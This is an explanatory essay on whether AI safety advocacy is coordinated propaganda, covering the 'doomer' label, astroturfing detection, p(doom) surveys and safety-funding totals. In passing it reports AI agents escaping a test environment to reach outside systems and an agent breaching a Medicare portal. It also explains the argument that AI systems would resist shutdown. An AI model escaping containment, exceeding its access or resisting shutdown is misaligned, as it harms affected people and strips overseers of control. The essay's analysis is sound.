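# The charge that AI safety advocacy is coordinated propaganda, and the label "doomer"

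## What the charge says and what would show it to be true

AI safety advocates try to persuade people or governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and should be slowed, tested or regulated. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Critics say that public fear of AI comes from a campaign in which a handful of rich donors pay for the warnings, a network of allied groups spreads them, and the public mistakes them for the independent opinion of experts. These critics call the people who give the warnings "doomers".

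Many of those people study or build AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The respondents gave a median probability of 5% that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, used an open letter to ask laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). In July 2026, 1,300 employees of the leading American labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for the government to slow the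 automation of AI development.

Much of the money behind the advocacy comes from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes how EA grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and lists malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its causes. Some members, called "longtermists", believe that protecting future generations from catastrophe should come first, and they turned their attention to AI. The movement's best-known backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

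The largest funder associated with EA is Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's grantmaker, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. AI is only one of its causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. Other sources of safety money include the investor Jaan Tallinn, employees of the AI labs and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have large stakes in the AI industry's success. Coefficient Giving certainly has some stake, because the Against Malaria Foundation announced in October 2026 that the grantmaker had promised it future equity from AI and biosecurity investments. These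 holdings do not fit well with the simple claim that the donors stand to profit from a slowdown.

The accusers are a mixed group too. In September 2026 President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax", and his adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A milder form of the complaint came earlier from researchers who work on present harms such as biased algorithms. Bristow and colleagues report that these researchers saw the safety side as better organised and more coordinated, and worried that it drew money and attention away from them (some on the safety side dispute the imbalance). Wang (2026) states the charge in full in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review* that alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

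The charge contains five claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- Money: a few donors pay for the advocacy.
- Coordination: the recipients follow a shared plan.
- Concealment: someone hides the money or the plan.
- Insincerity: the speakers do not believe what they say.
- Effect: the campaign, and not events, made the public afraid.

People often infer from these five claims that the risk is not real. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because it is about machines and the five claims are about people.

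### Propaganda and astroturfing

The word "propaganda" was originally neutral. It comes from a body that the Vatican set up in 1622 to propagate the Catholic faith, and Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, say it lost its neutrality because that work included opposing Protestantism. They define propaganda broadly, as "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that serves the propagandist. The message can be true. They call propaganda white when the audience can see the real source and the information is roughly accurate, black when the source hides and spreads lies, and gray in between. Their examples include American television coverage of the Olympics, which they class as white, and advertising campaigns. By that standard, a good deal of organised AI safety advocacy is propaganda, and so is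 the AI industry's own publicity, which makes the charge true but not very informative.

Critics presumably mean something worse. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* (Bonard, Contesi and Marques, 2024) defends a narrower account that the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross proposed in 2002. For Ross, propaganda is an "epistemically defective message" used to persuade a large group of people on behalf of a political institution or cause. A message is defective if it is false, inappropriate, or connected to other beliefs in a misleading way. A wartime news service can therefore mislead people with true statements if it reports the battle with light losses and leaves out the one with heavy losses. Propaganda also doesn't have to stir emotion. Some tobacco companies used arguments that looked factual and scientific to attack the evidence linking smoking to cancer. The definition excludes honest petitioning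 and campaigning. Philosophers still disagree about it, and *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda* (Hyska, 2023) argues that some propaganda lacks the special tie to irrationality that Ross and others give it.

Under Ross's definition, nobody can show that the warnings are propaganda by tracing grants, because the test is whether the message misleads, and settling that means arguing about AI. A critic who says "this is propaganda, so the risk is not real" has therefore assumed the conclusion.

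Astroturfing is easier to define. It is organised and paid activity that poses as spontaneous public support. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) defines the political kind as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants "pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently". The deception is about who is speaking. A later paper by the same team, *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022), adds that such accounts may or may not spread false news. Someone could therefore say only true things about AI and still be astroturfing.

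### Money and coordination

The money claim is the easiest to check. Grant databases, tax filings and donor lists could support it by showing how much of a group's budget comes from a few sources and what the grants pay for. A grant's purpose is easy to overlook. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An investigation may supply advocates with material without being advocacy, so counting the whole grant as "messaging" would overstate the case. Small donations, volunteers and speakers with no grant all count against the claim. The 1,300 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also fit the claim poorly, since they work for the companies whose progress they want to slow.

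Coordination is harder to show. Wang's evidence concerns the two nonprofits that gave *Pacing the Frontier* organisational support, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA movement's online forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. Hedley later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group backed mainly by the AI company Anthropic. This suggests that the organisers move in the same circles and could easily have planned together, but it does not show that they were following a plan.

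Advocates clearly do some planning. Someone has to draft an open letter before 1,300 people can sign it, and Chen wrote his questions about grantmaking for an "AI safety strategy summit" in October 2026, then posted them online. The charge depends on the stronger claim that people who take donors' money also take direction on what to say and when. Briefs, contracts, message templates or meeting minutes would support that claim. Open disagreement among groups with the same donor would count against it, as would statements that predate the supposed plan.

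Without such documents, researchers look for traces in behaviour. An early study of Twitter, *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010), concentrated on how a message spread rather than what it said. Schoch and colleagues explain that campaigns can be detected this way because the organiser hires people who have no great stake in the cause and cannot watch them closely. These people do as little work as they can, so they copy text and post during office hours. Members of the team wrote in *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019) that the sign to look for is a group of accounts, because a single account may reveal little.

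Their method links two accounts if both post the same text within one minute, or if both retweet the same message within one minute on at least ten occasions. The team ran it on 33 large campaigns, nearly all of which Twitter had exposed, and it identified 74% of the accounts on average. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it identified more than 80% while wrongly flagging about 1% of comparison users. Twitter may have found the campaigns by similar means, which would inflate these results, so the team included a South Korean case in which the account names came from secret service agents' laptops.

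Shared belief can produce patterns that look like coordination. People who read the same forums and share the same worries will react to a piece of news on the same day, and often pass on the same post about it. Most of Schoch and colleagues' false alarms came from ordinary retweeting, which anyone can decide to do alone. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, found some of the patterns typical of state campaigns in legitimate political communities, and they warn that a yes-or-no classifier will count too many accounts as part of a campaign. Schoch and colleagues object to the comparison because staff often run politicians' accounts, which hardly behave like those of ordinary citizens. When they tested a real grassroots campaign, in which Germans urged each other to get vaccinated, they found about as much copying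 as in a random sample of users. So the strict test, identical posts in the same minute, seems fairly reliable. Looser signs, such as a common theme, common friends or a busy week, are much weaker evidence, and Wang's evidence is of this kind.

The strict test has limits of its own. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers and found no agreed statistical baseline for how much similarity to expect without coordination. It also points out that coordination need not have a centre. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit together drove up the price of GameStop shares with nobody in charge. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that the field has had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. A negative result also doesn't rule out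 coordination, because the method detects lazy copying and might well miss a campaign whose members took care to use their own words.

### Concealment, insincerity and effect

A contract that forbids disclosure, or a payment routed through an intermediary to hide the donor's name, would support the concealment claim. A public list of grants counts against it. Facebook drew the same distinction in its 2018 rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which covered people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Mannocci and colleagues describe a case that such rules leave out, in which teenagers on TikTok organised in June 2020 to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them because they had used no fake accounts and had not tried to mislead Facebook's users.

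Wang found many of the links in public sources: Encode AI's own list of supporters, federal records of political donations and a LinkedIn profile. These sources support the claim about money but weaken the claim that it was concealed. Still, a donor list on a website doesn't inform a viewer who sees only a thirty-second clip, so the concealment claim depends on what the audience could have known when the message reached it.

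The best evidence of insincerity would be private messages that contradict public statements, or a change of opinion that follows a payment. A record of the same opinion from before the money arrived is evidence of sincerity, as is a real personal sacrifice. Agreement between grant recipients and their donor is weak evidence of insincerity, because donors look for people who already agree with them. People can also be sincere when someone directs their campaign. *Trend Alert* (2021) describes Twitter campaigns in an Indian general election in which organisers told people what to promote, and at least the occasional participants were genuine supporters. Even some accusers distinguish coordination from insincerity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attacked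 the publicity around him and called the media strategy orchestrated, but allowed that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

Effect is the hardest of the five to establish. It would take surveys of the same people before and after they saw the messages, or an experiment with a comparison group that never saw them. If fear rose before the campaign began, or rose equally among people it did not reach, that would count against the claim. Other events also make the campaign's effect hard to isolate. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Two days later members of Congress introduced bills on AI, and the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. A poll taken that August would have measured reactions to the incident, the bills and the letter together.

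Finally, even if all five claims were proved, the risk could still be real. Knowing who paid for the tobacco companies' arguments was a good reason to distrust them, but it took medical evidence to show that smoking causes cancer. Funding matters much more when judging testimony than when judging an argument or experiment that the reader can check. If one donor pays ten experts who agree, a reader should probably count fewer than ten independent opinions. Bristow and colleagues record a complaint from the safety side that its critics offer pejoratives such as "fearmongering" in place of arguments. That complaint is fair against anyone who proves the five claims but doesn't address the arguments about the risk itself.

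### One sentence from two speakers

An invented case shows how one of the claims can be true when another is false. A foundation provides most of a think tank's budget, and the think tank says so on its website. Its director writes, "No company should release a powerful AI system until outsiders have tested it," a view the director has held since long before the grant. A month later, without the director's knowledge, an agency working for the same foundation pays a video maker $5,000 to say that sentence to her followers. The agency sends her the wording, picks the day and forbids her to mention the payment.

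| Claim | Think tank | Video maker |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Holds | Holds |
| Coordination | Fails: the director chose the words alone | Holds: the agency set the words and the day |
| Concealment | Fails: the website names the donor | Holds: the contract forbids disclosure |
| Insincerity | Fails: the view came before the grant | Unknown: she may well agree with the sentence |
| Effect | Unknown without audience data | Unknown without audience data |

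A critic who compared the two statements would be right that the wording matches and that the money has one source, but wrong to conclude that the director was reading from a script. Software that looks for identical posts within a minute of each other would miss the pair because they are a month apart. In Jowett and O'Donnell's terms, the think tank's statement is white propaganda and the video is closer to gray. If the agency hired a hundred video makers and had each of them pose as a worried citizen, that would be astroturfing. Neither the $5,000 nor an astroturfing campaign would help to answer whether outsiders ought to test powerful AI systems before their release.

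## The word "doomer" and how it is used in argument

People who worried about oil called themselves doomers long before anyone used the word about AI. By 2008 it had appeared on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts its final decline. Many forum members expected that decline to bring down industrial society. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who accepted the name, used his website to urge readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, advised fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

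In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had "simply stopped trying". They took the ending from "boomer". A year later, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that the world could no longer prevent a climate catastrophe, and discussion of his essay brought the word to a general audience. The climate scientist Michael Mann later attacked "doomist framing" because he thought it led to inaction.

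The word "doomer" already suggested giving up when people began to apply it to AI. That sense does not fit most AI safety advocates, who campaign for laws and tests that they think could prevent the catastrophe. The closest match to the older sense is probably an April 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. He thought humanity's chances were so poor that he proposed "death with dignity" as a goal.

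### Description, self-description and dismissal

The AI sense spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and FLI's open letter of March 2023. Some writers use it to describe a position. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, August 2025) used the word, in quotation marks, for one side of an argument about where AI was heading. Others apply it to themselves, often with a qualification. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, titled a 2023 post "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that Alexander put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in three in that post and one in five elsewhere.

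The dismissive use of "doomer" is about as old. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which discusses the FLI letter, claimed to be jealous of AI doomers because "having no evidence and no nuance is extremely convenient". Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* was gentler, allowing that doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith while others exploited them.

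By 2025 the word had reached the US government. In the post that Lichtenberg reported, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." His first reason was that the narratives had assumed one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading companies kept overtaking one another. His second was that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Anyone can check these claims, and the second looks less secure since OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

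In the autumn of 2026, "doomer" appeared widely in headlines, and writers disagreed about the motive behind the warnings. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, blamed a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. Two days later, Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. The other side also uses a label. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, called opponents "deniers", which is a strong word for people who dispute a forecast because it suggests they refuse to face established facts.

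### "Decel", "EA cult" and TESCREAL

"Decel", short for decelerationist, comes from people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. It describes a policy position, so it could apply to someone who wants a slowdown to protect jobs and has never thought about extinction. "EA cult" suggests that effective altruists believe what they do because their group believes it, so it fits badly anyone who reached the same worry independently of the movement.

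TESCREAL is the most ambitious of these labels. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined it as an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements aim to use technology or careful reasoning to transform humanity's future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements overlap in membership, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics and help to drive the race to build human-level AI. They group people who dread superintelligence with people who are eager for it, so a TESCREAList need not be a doomer. Historians can test this account of intellectual history, but the label becomes a dismissal when a critic uses it instead of answering an argument.

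Criticism of a group and criticism of its reasoning often come in the same sentence. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of EA. He described the habit as starting from a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious assumption after another. Only the criticism of the reasoning might bear on whether they are right about AI, because long chains of assumptions are fragile. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is only about 33% likely. A defender can respond with an argument about AI, for example that the steps are not independent or that there are several routes to disaster.

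### Who counts as a doomer

When critics use the word to dismiss a warning, the argument usually runs like this, though few spell it out:

1. This speaker is a doomer.
2. Doomers are paid, cultish or pathological.
3. So we can ignore the warning.

An obvious place to look for a definition of "doomer" is p(doom), a half-joking term for the probability that a person gives to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. AI researchers have shared these estimates with each other for years, and in September 2026 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained the term to general readers.

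The largest body of data comes from surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The median was also 5% in the 2016 survey, although the question was worded differently.

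Individual estimates vary much more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the probability at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. The table also includes figures from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

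| Who | Estimate | What the number is about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe from AI | Field |
| Median researcher in the 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years | Klainerman |
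| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, whether the AI or its users cause it | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 50% | Doom shortly after AI reaches human level | Alexander |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
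| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Above 95% | Extinction after humans lose control of superintelligence | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |

These people are answering different questions. Amodei's figure includes harm that people do with AI, while Williams's assumes that governments and companies fail to act, and could be far lower if they act. Reports of the same person's estimate can also differ. *The three main doctrines* puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's at 50%, while Alexander quotes him as saying 10% to 50%.

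Critics could call almost anyone in the table except LeCun a doomer. The label could therefore cover both someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 95%. Moving from the first view to the second would take evidence 361 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, because the odds change from 1:19 to 19:1. Both people might want outsiders to test powerful AI systems, but the first could reasonably go on working at an AI company, while the second would probably want the company shut down.

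A numerical cut-off would help define "doomer", but every choice has awkward results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the question, gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. A 10% cut-off would therefore label all of them doomers. Alexander says more than half gave at least 10% in the 2024 edition, which drew 1,580 researchers. A cut-off above 50% would exclude Amodei and even Christiano.

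Defining "doomer" by the policies a person supports works no better. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The label seems a poor fit for them, since their statement opens by saying that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future".

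The surveys also have critics. In early 2024, many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the alarm. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods look less robust than they are. One concern is that researchers who were afraid of AI were more likely to respond. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which eases this concern but doesn't show what non-respondents believe.

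Survey results depend heavily on who answers. When the Harvard team put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience at a public event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The team thought one likely reason was that the audience had chosen to attend. A larger doubt is whether skill at building AI makes anyone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation. I trust these surveys as evidence that opinions vary widely, but much less as estimates of the risk.

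Field's survey offers the best support for the idea that "doomer" describes a real group. In it, 111 experts rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that humans can always switch them off. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge. The second group knew more AI safety concepts and slightly less about machine learning.

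These are tendencies, and many people fall between them. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Their two answers are not enough to sort these people into doomers and non-doomers. The sample was also small. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship, made up 9% of respondents.

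### Paid, cultish or pathological

The second line of the argument generalises about a varied group. Some people who warn about AI draw salaries from safety donors, but others gave up money to speak. Alexander's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. A critic who claims only that most doomers are paid still has to show that this particular speaker is one of them.

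Calling a community "cultish" should mean more than that its members know each other. One would expect a cult to punish dissent, but people in this community disagree in public about nearly everything except that the danger deserves attention. On LessWrong, the forum most closely associated with them, one commenter objected to a critique called *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, saying that most people who want to buy time want it for technical research, not to build institutions as the critic had assumed. The same commenter doubted that even a century of work would solve the technical problems.

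Still, members of a close community can talk each other into a belief. Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety concepts, and took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. A critic could argue from the same correlation that people pick up the vocabulary and the fear together. Or people who are already afraid may seek out the vocabulary. A survey that questions each person only once can't show which explanation is right.

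Critics have treated fear of AI as a pathology in several ways. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng (December 2025), tries to explain why some knowledgeable people hold views based "less on science than science fiction". In September 2026 Scott Alexander complained that Steven Pinker had said, or had boosted others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, lead unconventional lives or are paranoid. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied calling Alexander names and said that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered Pinker's arguments one by one, but also called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

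Psychology can explain why a person believes something, whether or not it is true. Such an explanation discredits the belief only if the person would have held it regardless of the evidence. To show that, a critic who calls fear of AI paranoid needs signs of paranoia other than the fear itself. Without them, the critic is assuming that AI is not dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

### Why the warning can't simply be ignored

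Even if a critic overcomes both obstacles and the speaker really is a paid and paranoid member of a cult, rejecting the warning on that ground alone commits the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. Discrediting the speaker only leaves the listener with the evidence they had before hearing the warning.

Poisoning the well is a related trick, which is to attack a speaker in advance so that the audience will discount whatever they say. John Henry Newman used the image in 1864 against Charles Kingsley, who had accused the Catholic clergy of caring little for truth. Readers who believed Kingsley would see any reply from Newman, a Catholic priest, as another deception. "Doomer" in a headline can likewise lead readers to discount an argument before they read it. It can even make denials count as evidence, since people expect a cult member to deny being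 in a cult.

People who defend the warnings can also mistake their opponents' motives for evidence about the risk. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders with "less-than-pure motivations" are promoting the attacks on AI safety. That may be a good reason to scrutinise the critics, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Johnston accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

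The critics have a much stronger case when a claim rests on testimony. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave readers an insider's estimate but no way to check it, so they could only decide how far to trust the researcher. A speaker's money, friendships, career and any sacrifices they have made are all relevant to that decision. Their record of past predictions is relevant too, which is why Alexander was entitled to point out that Pinker had doubted further AI progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

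Most p(doom) figures are testimony of this kind. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points", which seems a fair description of numbers given without any reasoning. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the researchers' survey question. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models have no pay, donors or social life to influence their answers, but they learned from human writing, so they hardly provide an independent opinion either.

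By contrast, anyone can inspect the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system generally can't finish a task once it has been turned off, so many different goals would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. A reader can ask whether current systems have goals in the relevant sense, or whether training could remove the tendency, and can look for experiments. Readers can also inspect Pinker's main objection and Alexander's reply, and neither man's income affects who is right. Pinker says that intelligence is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that observation and experiment limit what any system can know. Alexander replies that each generation of models has been smarter than the last, and that his case only needs this to continue past the human level.

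In practice the two kinds of case overlap. Few readers can check all of a technical paper, so they take some of it on trust, and the author's interests are relevant to that part.

### What critics say in defence of the word

Pinker wants to separate AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom, which he doesn't, so he needs a name for the second. One of his targets is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its two endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and then sends drones after the survivors. Few words would describe this more accurately than "doom". Pinker also applies the adjective to scenarios rather than people, so he can say that he isn't insulting anyone.

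Other critics say the word describes a harmful set of priorities. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, and Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argued that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making such ordinary security failures worse. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed Kaplan about where he thinks the real risks lie. These arguments concern what a belief leads people to neglect and don't depend on anyone's motives. One could test Korman's argument by checking whether the labs most worried about extinction have worse security than the rest.

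These defences work best when the critic says exactly which belief the word refers to, and badly when the critic applies it to a person rather than a scenario, because the person may not hold the belief. Robbins, in a parody of Ayn Rand, observes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. A reader who knew only that one of the two was a doomer would not guess that. The phrase "people who think extinction is more likely than not" is clumsier, but it would exclude Amodei and the median AI researcher.

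## The funding totals behind the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The billion-dollar figure behind David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In a December 2023 Techdirt article, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. She thought the money explained how a subculture had become so influential, with its warnings passing from the mass media through lobbyists to politicians. One of her examples was the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She reported that more than 90% of the center's funds came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

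Weiss-Blatt used public records from the websites of EA organisations and two donation databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Open Philanthropy gave most of the money. The rest came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange financed, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. She left out grants for problems such as privacy, disinformation and the effect of AI on jobs.

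She later raised the total to "over $1 Billion" in a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. She pointed out that two funding summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had omitted FLI's $665 million. Including it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, took up Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that he called public distrust of AI manufactured and blamed "propaganda money" for changing the American debate. As evidence of that change, he cited polling that found people in China far more positive about AI than Americans. Weiss-Blatt had traced much of the funding to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In Roytburg's account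 of her work, these donors had paid for efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk. Sacks's claim was therefore much stronger than her total supports, since money for studying a risk may never fund messages to the public.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson said the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. This reply answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy opposes technology, but not the question of how much it had spent on persuading the public.

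Organizations outside the United States have also made versions of the charge. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, wrote that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically" and that billionaires' money had influenced research, public debate and political decisions.

### What makes up the billion

More than half of the $1.1 billion is a single gift of cryptocurrency, with a market value of about $665 million, that Buterin made to FLI in 2021. The other figures in the total are what funders gave away, so adding this one mixes money received with money spent. FLI also couldn't have sold that much of a thinly traded cryptocurrency at the quoted price. One commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post that adds up grants by funder, guessed that FLI might get $300 million from a $600 million gift. The post estimates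 that FLI made only $5 million in grants in 2024, though FLI also runs its own campaigns. Weiss-Blatt's December 2023 article attributed nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Elon Musk, which can only be right for accounts that leave out Buterin's gift.

Her original figure of half a billion dollars is better supported. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $336 million from Open Philanthropy since 2017, $53 million from SFF since 2019, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and about $10 million from the LTFF since 2017. The total, $431 million, is reasonably close. But the post was meant to measure funding for AI safety *research*, and Weiss-Blatt's list of exclusions matches the post's almost word for word. If she took her figures from there, much of what Sacks called propaganda money went to research, although the post also counts some grants to policy groups.

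Half a billion dollars over ten years is an average of $50 million a year, a useful number to have in mind when comparing it with spending by the AI industry's political groups. Safety funding has grown enormously since then. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A critic who wanted a billion-dollar figure could now get one from a single funder in a single year, without counting Buterin's gift at all. (These are commitments, and some grants pay out over two or three years.)

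AI's share of this funder's giving has also grown, from about 12% in the LessWrong post's figures for Open Philanthropy to roughly a third in 2025. The 2025 share is the $351 million divided by the total of just over $1 billion that *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports for all causes.

Even for one funder in one year, the total depends on what is counted. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants on Open Philanthropy's website for 2024, with about two months of the year left. The LessWrong overview later put the funder's AI safety grants for the year at $63.6 million. Open Philanthropy's own figure was $168 million, six times the first. All three could be correct. The smallest omits grants that the funder had not yet published and, as a commenter on that analysis noted, a good deal of training funded from a separate budget.

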